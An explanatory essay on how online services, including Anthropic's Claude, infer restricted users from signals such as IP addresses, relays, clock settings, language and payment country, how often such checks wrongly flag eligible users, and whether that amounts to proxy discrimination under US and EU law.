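# Inferring restricted users from technical signals: accuracy, evasion and who is wrongly flagged

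## What access rules restrict and which signals stand in for it

Many online services turn away some users because of their location, residence, citizenship or their employer's ownership. Banks and payment companies do this under sanctions law, film services because studios sell licences country by country, and AI developers partly for national security. The operator seldom observes any of these facts, so it has to guess whether a rule applies from the user's network address, some device settings and perhaps a card number. It can therefore block people the rule allows or admit people it excludes.

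The independent Russian news outlet Meduza describes one such case in *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). A Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa subscribed to Claude, the American company Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic asked him to prove his identity and blocked his account as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for the subscription. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, and Meduza found no restriction by nationality or citizenship in the company's regional policy. Meduza reported that Anthropic gave him no reason and had not commented on the complaints.

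This may be a mistake, depending on which fact about him the rule concerns, and his passport shows only his nationality. If all that matters is that he is in New Zealand, Anthropic turned away a customer it had undertaken to serve. If he works for a company registered in Russia, Anthropic's rules exclude him wherever he is. He could also easily have opened his account before he emigrated, and Anthropic's help article *Identity verification on Claude* lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after an identity check. (A differently worded version, Anthropic's *Identity verification*, has a shorter list without that reason.) Meduza's article doesn't say who employs him or where he signed up, so an outsider cannot tell whether he is a *restricted user*, meaning a person or company that a rule really excludes, or an *eligible user*, one that the rule allows.

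### Four things a rule may turn on

**Present location.** Anthropic offers its chatbot only to customers "physically located in" a supported region, and its page *Where can I access Claude?* lists the places. Under such a rule, people can gain or lose access by travelling, so a New Zealander loses it on a trip to Moscow. *Geoblocking* is refusing or limiting service according to the country a user appears to be in. Restrictions can also apply to part of a country. In November 2026, *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа* (2026), from Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, reported that Anthropic had left Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions off its list. Russia claims these parts of Ukraine as its own. With such exclusions, an operator who knows only that a user is in Ukraine cannot tell whether to serve them.

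**Residence.** A person's residence does not change when they go on holiday, and some sanctions depend on it. In February 2022 the European Union forbade banks to accept deposits above €100,000 from Russian nationals and people residing in Russia, but exempted anyone with a residence permit in a member state. The limit therefore applied to a Serb living in Moscow but not to a Russian living in Berlin with a permit. Residence may also matter in the New Zealand case. Users told Meduza that the bans affected people who live outside Russia but have no residence permit elsewhere. Reviewers may be treating a Russian passport without a foreign permit as a sign of living in Russia, but this is a guess, since Anthropic has not explained the bans.

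**Nationality.** People keep their citizenship wherever they go. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The company disabled both models for every customer rather than sort customers by nationality, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Restricting more people than the law requires, to be safe, is called *over-compliance*.

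Some access rules restrict companies based on who owns or controls them, and apply to individual users only as employees of those companies. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the company's regional limits to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. Chinese companies, among others, had been using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Anthropic argued that the law in unsupported regions can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what its staff want.

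A company's stake held "indirectly" can be measured at each step or by multiplying the stakes. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore company that owns 60% of a Dutch one, there is a majority stake at each step, but the Beijing company's share of the Dutch company is only 36%. Anthropic did not specify in the announcement which measure counts, though its emphasis on control favours the first.

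Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8 and effective November 12, restated the rule and presented the regional part as a clarification. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November lists of supported regions and found them identical, although Russian media had reported a new ban. According to Meduza, the rules exclude people physically located in an unsupported region; companies registered there, including their employees abroad; and companies in which people or organisations from such regions directly or indirectly hold a controlling stake. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) adds that the staff's citizenship and location make no difference, and that the limits also cover models sold through cloud platforms and resellers.

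Press summaries word the rule on owners differently. Meduza refers to people and organisations "from" unsupported regions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) refers to people and organisations "there". If a Russian moves to Tbilisi and founds a Georgian company that she wholly owns, the company is eligible under the EconoTimes wording. Under Meduza's wording, it may not be if "from" means origin. The founder herself is a *diaspora user*, someone with origins in a restricted country who lives elsewhere and is eligible.

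### What each signal observes

An operator that cannot directly observe location, residence, nationality or ownership uses a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for the trait. Network engineers also use the word for a server that forwards a user's traffic to its destination. Here, "proxy" always means the stand-in signal, and any such server is a *relay*, whether it is a virtual private network (VPN), a network proxy or a reseller's gateway.

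The most common signal is the internet address. Every request comes from one, because the reply needs somewhere to go. Registries assign addresses in blocks to network operators, and commercial databases match the blocks to countries and often to cities, a technique known as *IP geolocation*. The address shows where the traffic leaves a network for the open internet, but it doesn't identify the sender. A household, an office or thousands of customers of a mobile company can share one address, and if the traffic passes through a relay, the address belongs to the relay.

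*Why am I being informed that the model is unavailable* (2026), a March support thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, describes a user who reported being in Japan but could not choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic, although both companies' own apps worked. Cursor's support staff replied that the editor determines a user's region from the IP address that reaches its servers. The user's diagnostic log pointed to a relay running on the same computer, and the staff member suspected that it sent Cursor's traffic out through a Chinese address, even if a lookup website displayed a Japanese one. If so, the same user appeared to be in different countries to different services. The user did not confirm the diagnosis in the thread.

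The registries also record which organisation holds each block. This *network owner* may be a broadband company, a university, a cloud provider or sometimes a named firm. A request from a block held by a Chinese manufacturer probably comes from one of its offices, but an employee working from home appears as an ordinary customer of a broadband company.

Lists of *known relay addresses* come from VPN companies' published servers, data centres' address blocks and scanning. The operator can infer from a match that the traffic probably came through a relay and that the apparent country is therefore unreliable, but not what the real country is. Some people use a relay to get round a regional limit, others because their employer requires it. Business customers pose a related problem. Greenberg Traurig points out that their staff may reach a model through internal tools without logging in to the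 provider's service, so the provider may see only the company's server.

A web page or program can also read the device's time zone setting, such as "Asia/Shanghai" or "Europe/Moscow". Phones usually update this setting to match their location, while a desktop computer may keep whatever its owner once chose. Switching on a VPN does not normally change the time zone, so an operator who distrusts the IP address may compare the two. A New York address with a Shanghai time zone looks suspicious, but a traveller who never reset a laptop produces the same mismatch.

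Language provides two signals. The first is the user's preferred *interface language*. Browsers send a ranked list of preferred languages with each request, and programs can read the language setting of the operating system. The second is the *language of the text typed*, which is harder to determine because software has to identify it from the words. It describes the message rather than the writer, who may have pasted in a document to translate. The same language can also be used in several countries. Russian is an everyday language for many people in Kazakhstan, Latvia and Israel, and Singapore uses the same simplified Chinese characters as mainland China.

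The *hostname of a custom gateway* matters mainly for programmers' tools. Many of these let the user replace the model provider's server address with that of a gateway, a relay that forwards requests to the provider. Companies run gateways to log use and control spending, and resellers run them to sell access. Software on the user's machine can read the gateway's name, which may end in ".cn" or contain a company's domain. Because the name belongs to an intermediary, it is decent evidence about a large company that runs its own gateway under its own name, weaker evidence about a reseller's customer, and no evidence if the name is neutral. OpenAI also places requirements on intermediaries. EconoTimes reports that since November 20, 2026, the company has required approval for outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, and expects them to look into suspected violations.

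*Payment country* is inferred from the card's first digits, which identify the issuing bank, and from the billing address the customer supplies. Anthropic tells customers with a declined card to check the billing address and country of origin against its supported billing locations. The signal shows where someone has a bank account, and migrants often keep an account in their former country for years. It is unavailable for users of a free plan, who need no card.

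None of the signals on this list shows a user's nationality. An operator needs a document to establish that, and Anthropic's checks ask for one. The weaker signals still matter, because an identity check can follow access from an unsupported area or unauthorised resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). A guess based on technical signals can therefore help decide who has to show a passport.

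| Rule | Trait | Usual signal | Gap between signal and trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's regional limits | Where the user is now | Internet address, with lists of known relays | A relay changes the apparent place; a list reveals the relay but not the country behind it |
| The EU's 2022 limit on deposits | Where the person lives | Proof of address or residence permit; online, payment country and time zone | Cards and clock settings can outlast a move |
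| The US order of June 2026 | Nationality | Passport; online, at best a guess from language | People in many countries share a language, and citizens of one country live in many |
| Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 | Who owns or controls the company | Network owner, gateway hostname, billing details | Ownership is a matter of company registers and chains of shareholdings, which no request contains |
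| Anthropic's rule on employees, as restated in November 2026 | Who employs the user | Network owner, gateway hostname | An employee on a home connection and a private account leaves no trace of the employer |

### Counting the mistakes

A *false flag*, or false positive, is an eligible user whom the operator treats as restricted. A *missed user*, or false negative, is a restricted user who gets through. Suppose a service has 100 users, of whom 10 are restricted, and flags 17 based on a signal. At least 7 of those 17 are false flags.

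| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Eligible | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all users who are restricted, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The *false flag rate* is the share of eligible users whom the operator flags, here 9 in 90, which is also 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged users who are restricted, here 8 in 17, or about 47%. The last two are easy to confuse. This service flags one in ten eligible users, but more than half of the users it flags are eligible.

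How many restricted users an operator misses and how many permitted users it wrongly flags depend partly on how sure it wants to be before it acts. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new versions of Anthropic's Usage Policy. The old version allowed the company to suspend a user if it learned of a violation, while the new one (*Usage Policy*, 2026) allows this if the company suspects there may have been one. The new version also adds a warning and a limit on use as milder responses. The regional rules are a separate document, though Anthropic binds its consumers to both. With the same signals, acting on suspicion should mean fewer missed users and more false flags, unless a careful review follows.

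Nobody outside Anthropic can fill in such a table for Claude. EconoTimes reports that, as of November 12, 2026, the company had not released totals for identity checks or account closures. Even with all its records, Anthropic would have trouble filling in the top row, because it does not know which restricted users it has missed. It can count false flags only when the people flagged appeal and someone finds out whether they were actually restricted.

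## When a proxy counts as discrimination, in theory and in law

If an operator's false flags fall mostly on eligible users with ties to one country, those users have a grievance beyond their lost accounts, because the service may have treated them worse because of their origins. *Proxy discrimination* is treating people worse through a signal that stands in for a protected trait, such as national origin. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, describes a lending algorithm that ignores race but refuses applicants who went to a particular high school. Few people defend such practices, but people disagree about what makes a signal an objectionable proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, calls the definition "far from obvious".

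An imaginary service can show where the definitions part. It excludes people who are physically in mainland China and nobody else, and it bans every account whose device clock uses the "Asia/Shanghai" setting. Among those it bans is a student from Chengdu who now lives in Lisbon and keeps her laptop on Shanghai time so that she knows when to phone her parents. The service has 10,000 users:

| | Chinese origin | Other origin |
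|---|---|---|
| All users | 400 | 9,600 |
| In China (restricted) | 50 | 10 |
| In China and flagged | 48 | 8 |
| Outside China (eligible) | 350 | 9,590 |
| Outside China and flagged | 35 | 10 |
| False flag rate | 10% | 0.1% |

The check catches 56 of the 60 users in China. It also wrongly flags 45 users, 35 of whom are of Chinese origin, a group that makes up only 3.5% of eligible users. The clock is plainly a proxy for location, which the rule lawfully concerns. Whether it is also a proxy for origin depends on how "proxy" is defined.

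### Choosing a signal in order to reach the trait

On the narrowest view, a signal is a proxy for origin only if someone chose it to stand in for origin. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), law professor Deborah Hellman's main example of an intentional account. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men, according to *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025). The Court refused to treat this as sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

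By that standard, the Lisbon student has a case if a manager chose the clock to reduce the number of Chinese customers, but not if the service chose it to find people in China, even if its engineers foresaw that emigrants would be harmed.

An employer can discriminate by proxy even if it is wrong about the correlation. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, discuss *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), in which an employer had fired a man whose pension was close to vesting. The Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, but added that the case would be different if the employer had targeted people near their pensions because it assumed they were older. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of the rival definitions, sees a problem with counting mistaken beliefs, since then "bigots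 get to think proxies into existence".

In *Discrimination by Proxy* (1997), Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole asked why the law forbids discrimination even when race or sex accurately predicts what the decision-maker wants to know. According to Tschantz, their answer was that a flat ban also prohibits inaccurate discrimination, and that openly using the trait reinforces negative attitudes towards the group. Neither reason applies to a covert proxy that predicts well, so Alexander and Cole hesitated to condemn one while it stayed covert, though they thought someone would eventually find out.

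Alexander and Cole also considered a school whose criterion works through its link with race, though no one there knows why it works. They thought the school's ignorance made it innocent but were uneasy about rewarding it. Once the school learns the reason, keeping the policy looks morally much the same as adopting it knowingly. Suppose the imaginary service took its clock check from a machine-learning model, and an engineer later draws up the table above. Under *Feeney* her discovery changes little, because knowing about an effect differs from wanting it. Alexander and Cole would compare keeping the check to introducing it knowingly, and they left open whether even knowingly introducing it would be acceptable.

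### Signals that work only through the trait

Prince and Schwarcz say proxy discrimination happens when a neutral practice harms a protected group and its usefulness derives, "at least in part", from the fact that it harms that group. It need not be intentional. In their example, a life insurer's AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that promotes genetic testing for African Americans. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry certain cancer-related gene variants, so the insurer is discriminating by genetics. It is probably not discriminating by race, even if black customers pay more, because membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

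The test is therefore to add the protected trait to the statistical model and see whether the signal still improves the prediction. Of the 400 users of Chinese origin, 12.5% are in China, compared with 58% of the 83 who have a Shanghai clock. Among everyone else, the share is 0.1% overall and 44% for those with a Shanghai clock. The clock predicts location within each group, so on this account it is not a proxy for origin, and the student's ban is an ordinary mistake. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) gives an example with the same structure. A model that scores people's vocabulary may disadvantage religious people if religion and education are related, but the paper classes this as indirect discrimination without a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense.

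Hellman objects that the test misses too many cases. If a bank's algorithm refuses loans by zip code, black and Latino borrowers suffer, but zip code also tracks wealth and income and would predict repayment even among people of one race. The test would therefore not count it as a proxy for race, although most people consider it the standard example. Her objection is strongest if the signal's predictive power must come *only* from the trait, as she states the test. Prince and Schwarcz's own definition uses the looser "at least in part". Under that wording, zip code could be partly a proxy. For the clock, an auditor would have to measure how much of its predictive power disappears when origin is added to the model.

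The conclusion can reverse if the model's target changes. Suppose the service trains its model on accounts that its reviewers closed in the past, and that these reviewers closed accounts with Chinese passports wherever the holders lived. The outcome then depends on origin, and the clock helps predict it because it indicates origin. Prince and Schwarcz would find proxy discrimination here even if the engineers were unaware of it. They think AI systems are bound to do this whenever a forbidden trait predicts the target and the system has no more direct measure of what makes the trait predictive. Deleting the obvious proxies only leads the system to less obvious ones. The remedy is simpler when the rule is really about location, because the operator can collect better evidence of location.

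### Tracing how origin reaches the decision

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) represents causes as arrows between variables. Its first example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, though they did slightly better within departments. The paper calls department choice a *resolving variable* because gender influences it in a way that one accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if a chain of arrows leads from the protected trait to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

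In the student's case, one causal path runs from origin to location (people born in China are more likely to be there), then to the clock, and then to the ban. This path is harmless if location counts as a resolving variable, which is reasonable when the rule lawfully depends on location. But origin also affects the clock directly, because people with family in China have a reason to keep Chinese time wherever they live. That path has no resolving variable, so the ban shows unresolved discrimination, which comes from using the clock as a signal rather than from the rule itself.

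The same paper also defines proxy discrimination itself. If P is the proxy and R the decision, there is none as long as, for any two values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

The "do" means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. To run the check, one would set randomly chosen users' clocks to Shanghai time and see whether more of them lose their accounts than other users do. More of them would, so the system fails the check. It would also fail for any other signal that affects its decisions, once an analyst had labelled that signal a proxy, and Kilbertus and colleagues leave that choice to the analyst. Their examples of proxies for protected traits include names and the languages people speak at home.

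Removing the offending signal may not be enough. Suppose the service computes a risk score

R = λ<sub>P</sub>P + λ<sub>X</sub>X,

where P is 1 for a Shanghai clock and 0 otherwise, and X measures the mismatch between clock and network address. A Shanghai clock raises X by an amount β. Setting the clock to p therefore contributes (λ<sub>P</sub> + λ<sub>X</sub>β)p to the score. With β = 0.5 and λ<sub>X</sub> = 2, a Shanghai clock still adds a full point even if the engineers give the clock itself a weight of zero. To cancel its influence they need λ<sub>P</sub> = −1, which means that the system must go on reading the clock in order to disregard it.

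Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that different causal structures can produce identical data. So even with complete figures on origins, locations, clocks and bans, an outsider could not in general tell whether the discrimination was unresolved without knowing or assuming why people have the clocks they have.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, instead inspect the program. They look for any intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected trait and also influences the output. The association must run both ways, so that the trait predicts the calculation as well as the reverse. Otherwise nearly every rich set of inputs would count, since between them they usually reveal any trait. Datta and colleagues measure the association between a calculation X and a trait Z as

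d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z),

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X when one knows Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for perfect proxies. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some calculation in it has an association of at least ε and changes the output with a probability of at least δ.

In the imaginary table, the clock's association with being in China is about 0.39, and its association with Chinese origin is about 0.11. Origin is a weak predictor of the clock setting because most people of Chinese origin outside China do not set their clocks to Shanghai time. An auditor with a threshold of 0.2 would conclude that the check uses location but not origin, while one with a threshold of 0.1 would conclude that it uses both. The mathematics does not determine the threshold. Datta and colleagues also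 leave the decision about whether a given use is wrong to human judgement, which they call a normative oracle.

Inspecting code can reveal proxy discrimination that outcomes hide. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses zip codes to favour white applicants, and hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing. Race and loan offers are then uncorrelated, but the calculation that sorts by race is still in the program. A service could similarly hide a proxy in its bans by also banning randomly chosen Norwegians.

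### Counting who bears the harm

In law, a neutral-looking rule has a *disparate impact* if it harms one group much more often than others, whatever the intent behind it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines how far this doctrine can deal with data-driven decisions. Barocas and Selbst also gave evidence to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, and stressed that such decisions can discriminate without anyone meaning it. They connect the difficulty of dealing with these decisions to an old disagreement about the purpose of discrimination law. On the anticlassification view, the law should stop people from sorting others by race or sex. On the antisubordination view, it should stop practices that keep disadvantaged groups down. The clock check sorts nobody by origin, so it is more troubling on the antisubordination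 view.

The measured impact depends on which users are compared. A rule of thumb in the federal government's 1978 guidelines on hiring treats a selection rate for one group below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Among all users, the clock check lets through 79% of people of Chinese origin and 99.8% of others, a ratio of 0.79, just under the threshold. Among eligible users only, the rates are 90% and 99.9%, a ratio of 0.90, well above it. Comparing eligible users is fairer, since people in China have no claim to the service. But that ratio doesn't show that eligible users of Chinese origin are nearly a hundred times as likely as other eligible users to lose their accounts.

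### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | What it turns on | Is the clock check discrimination by origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (*Feeney*) | Whether someone chose the clock to reach people of Chinese origin | No, if the aim was to find people in China |
| Predictive (Prince and Schwarcz) | Whether the clock loses its usefulness once origin is known | No, it still predicts location |
| Causal (Kilbertus and colleagues) | Whether origin affects the ban by a route other than location | Yes |
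| Two-way association and influence (Datta and colleagues) | Whether the program contains a strong, influential stand-in for origin | Depends on the threshold |
| Effects (Barocas and Selbst) | Whether people of Chinese origin suffer more often | Yes, subject to a defence of necessity |

Hellman also discusses what she calls the historical account, under which a signal is a proxy if past discrimination explains its link with the trait. This account fits American zip codes well but not device clocks set to Shanghai time, because emigrants keep that setting for their families' sake.

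Tschantz breaks all these definitions down into a few relationships, such as how well the signal can recreate the trait, whether the system uses the signal, and whether one explains the other. He finds no combination that is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, but thinks the term fits better as more of the relationships hold and as they grow stronger. A strict ban on proxies would outlaw almost all classification, since nearly everything correlates a little with race or origin.

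He also shows that signals can reveal more in combination. The language someone speaks at home is a much stronger sign of being an immigrant once one knows which country the home is in. Speaking Mandarin at home, for example, is much stronger evidence of migration in Lisbon than in Chengdu. A service that compares network addresses with clocks or languages to catch people using relays depends on such a combination, so it is more likely to single out diaspora users than one that checks the address alone.

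Hellman argues that it is a mistake to look for a single true meaning of "proxy". People want to know whether to treat a decision based on the signal as if it were based on the trait, and that depends on what discrimination is and why certain traits deserve protection. If discrimination concerns the decision-maker's own reasons, only the intentional account applies, and software hardly ever discriminates by proxy. If it concerns causes, the other accounts remain possible. Hellman thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. On that view, a clock setting is a weak candidate for proxy discrimination, since few people would see a time zone as a mark of inferiority, while language is a stronger one. The student in Lisbon may reasonably reply that losing an account for seeming Chinese is demeaning whichever setting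 raised the suspicion.

### American law on citizenship and language

US courts do not treat citizenship as national origin. Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, applied in 1969 for a job as a seamstress, and the Farah company turned her down because it hired only US citizens. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled for the company. It held that national origin means the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came, and that Farah was clearly not avoiding Mexicans, since more than 96% of its San Antonio employees had Mexican ancestry. But the Court also said that a citizenship rule is unlawful if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin, as when an employer hires foreigners of Anglo-Saxon background but refuses those of Mexican background.

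A ban on all foreign nationals, like the US order to Anthropic in June 2026, therefore resembles Farah's rule, while a ban on the citizens of a single country is closer to the Court's counterexample. Britain's Equality Act 2010, by contrast, includes nationality in its definition of race. New Zealand's Human Rights Act 1993 counts nationality and citizenship as part of national origins and applies to services offered to the public, so the Russian whom Anthropic locked out there could at least argue that this was national-origin discrimination, the argument that failed for Espinoza.

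Language is more closely tied to origin. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor had removed Latino jurors from a trial with Spanish-speaking witnesses, saying he doubted that these bilingual jurors would accept the interpreter's version of the testimony. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand. Justice Kennedy's lead opinion, for four justices, reasoned that the prosecutor had divided jurors by their expected conduct and not by ethnicity, even if this mostly excluded Latinos. It also accepted that for some groups a language might, "like skin color", have to count as "a surrogate for race". Under *Hernandez*, however, a believable neutral reason defeats a claim of intentional discrimination.

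The EEOC's 1980 guidelines counted a person's "linguistic characteristics" as part of national origin, and presumed that an employer breaks the law by requiring English at all times. The federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected the presumption in *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), reasoning that bilingual workers could easily comply with an English-only rule. Similarly, Datta and colleagues point out that American law does not treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, however closely they correlate with race. People also choose their clock and language settings, but unlike workers who know about an English-only rule, they can hardly comply when the operator keeps the signals it uses secret.

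### Which American laws reach an online service

*Espinoza* and *Spun Steak* both arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Other statutes cover customers, but with gaps.

Title II of the same Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a federal court in Virginia held that Title II did not cover AOL's chat rooms because they were not physical places. Section 1981 of Title 42 of the US Code, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens, and its text does not limit this right to shops and restaurants. The Supreme Court has read it to cover ancestry and ethnic characteristics but not place of origin alone. Claimants must prove intentional discrimination, and since *Comcast v. National Association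 of African American-Owned Media* (2020) they must also show that they would have got the contract but for their race. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 1981 stops private firms from refusing people because they are foreign citizens. The student could use Section 1981 if she had evidence that the service wanted to avoid ethnic Chinese customers, but the table of false flags would not be enough to prove this.

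California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is broader, covering business establishments of every kind and protecting national origin, citizenship, immigration status and primary language. In *White v. Square* (2019), a bankruptcy lawyer sued a payment company whose terms excluded his profession. The California Supreme Court held that someone who visits a website intending to use its service, and encounters terms that exclude him, may sue without first signing up. Claimants must still usually prove intentional discrimination, and the Act allows discrimination by verified immigration status where federal law requires it. A ban openly based on interface language would be much easier to challenge under this statute than one based on a device's clock.

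Discrimination claims based on effects alone have become harder to bring. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required high-school diplomas for jobs that did not need them, and Congress added the doctrine to Title VII in 1991. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held that private people could not sue federally funded programmes over effects alone, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own rules against unintended discriminatory effects in funded programmes. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring such claims under Title VII. Online customers seldom had federal claims of this kind even before these changes,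 except in fields such as credit and housing.

The administration has meanwhile strongly promoted the intentional account. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memorandum warning recipients of federal money about neutral criteria that function as proxies for protected traits. The memorandum, which Hellman quotes, gives "geographic targeting" as an example and treats such criteria as unlawful if someone designs or applies them intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait. It is aimed chiefly at diversity programmes, but the same reasoning would apply to a federally funded institution that screened out devices set to Shanghai time to keep out Chinese people.

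### European law on neighbourhoods, birthplaces and borders

European Union law considers intent and effects separately. Its 2000 directive on racial and ethnic equality covers goods and services offered to the public, but not differences of treatment based on nationality. Direct discrimination, treating someone worse because of ethnic origin, has almost no legal defence. Indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, is lawful if the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

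The leading case on location as a proxy for ethnic origin is *CHEZ* (C-83/14), which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2015. The electricity company CHEZ had mounted its meters on pylons six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, but at about 1.70 metres elsewhere. It said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery in the district and was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter and suspected that her bills were too high.

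The Court held that she could rely on the directive, which protects anyone who suffers the less favourable treatment together with the targeted group, whatever their own origin. It left Bulgarian judges to decide whether CHEZ had acted on ethnic grounds, but told them what might count as evidence. CHEZ had mounted meters high up only in districts known as Roma, had claimed that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering, and had treated every household there alike, whether or not anyone in it had tampered with a meter.

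A Dutch engineer flagged by the clock check because he forgot to reset his laptop after a trip to Shanghai is in the same position as Nikolova. If the service banned users with Shanghai clocks on ethnic grounds, he can complain just as the student can. Internal messages in which staff treated "Shanghai clock" and "Chinese user" as the same thing would be the sort of evidence the Court had in mind.

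The Court was far less receptive in *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017). A Danish finance company asked Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, for a copy of his passport or residence permit before it would lend him money for a car. It did not ask his Danish-born partner. Citing anti-money-laundering rules, the company required the extra document from every applicant whose driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and a few associated countries. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin and the company had treated everyone born outside those countries alike.

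This is counterintuitive, since birthplace is surely a better guide to origin than a clock. But the breadth of the category explains much of it, as it did in *Espinoza*. Farah refused all foreigners and Jyske Finans checked everyone born outside a large region, whereas CHEZ singled out districts associated with one people. A signal that points to a single country, such as a clock set to Shanghai time, is closer to *CHEZ*, though under *Jyske Finans* a claimant needs more than the signal itself.

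The EU also has a law aimed at geoblocking, Regulation 2018/302, in force since December 2018. It bars traders from blocking or limiting a customer's access to a website or app for reasons related to nationality, residence or place of establishment. It also bars them from refusing, for the same reasons, to sell cloud storage and other electronic services, except those mainly providing access to copyright works such as music. A separate article protects customers whose payment card comes from another member state. The preamble extends the rules to proxies, meaning criteria that lead to the same result as nationality or residence, such as the IP address, the choice of language and the country where the payment card was issued.

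The regulation protects people who live in the EU as well as its citizens, but not people in China. The imaginary service may therefore exclude users in Shanghai, but the student in Lisbon, as a resident of Portugal, could argue that it refused her for a reason related to where it thought she lived. Her chances of success would depend on the country. The European Court of Auditors reported in January 2025 that fines for breaches ranged from €26 in one member state to €5 million in another. The European Commission opened its own evaluation of the regulation the same year.

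### The defence of security and sanctions

A service accused of discriminating by proxy will answer that it has to keep restricted users out. This answer is often sincere, because the penalties for breaching sanctions are severe, but its weight depends on where the duty to exclude those users comes from.

Firms can satisfy American courts fairly easily. In a disparate-impact case, according to Prince and Schwarcz, the claimant first shows that a practice falls disproportionately on a protected group. The firm then shows that the practice serves a legitimate purpose rooted in business necessity, but it may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have served that purpose. Tschantz reports that necessity has come to include almost anything that furthers a firm's goals, and Prince and Schwarcz expect that firms using predictive AI will usually pass. James Grimmelmann and Daniel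 Westreich have argued for a stricter version, in which the firm must explain why its model works, not just show that it does. The clock check is most open to challenge over the less discriminatory alternative, because the service could ask flagged users for other evidence of where they are before banning them. That would spare most of the 45 people it now excludes by mistake.

The US statute behind most sanctions programmes also protects people from liability for what they do in good faith in reliance on it. The EU's 2014 regulation on freezing assets over Ukraine has a similar clause, but it excludes negligence, and a refusal based on one clock setting with no further inquiry might well be negligent. Neither clause protects a company that is applying its own policy. Anthropic's ownership rule is a business decision made for security reasons, and no sanctions statute obliges the company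 to apply it to every country on its list.

European courts ask more of a firm that gives security as its justification. In *CHEZ* the Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims, but told the Bulgarian judges to consider whether less intrusive means existed. It noted evidence that other electricity companies had stopped placing meters high up and used other techniques instead. Even if nothing else would work, the judges had to weigh the company's interest against the offence to a whole district and the residents' inability to check their bills. Within its scope, Regulation 2018/302 is stricter. A trader may block access to a website only where EU law, or a member state's law that complies with it, makes this necessary, and must give customers a clear and specific explanation in the language of the site they were trying to use.

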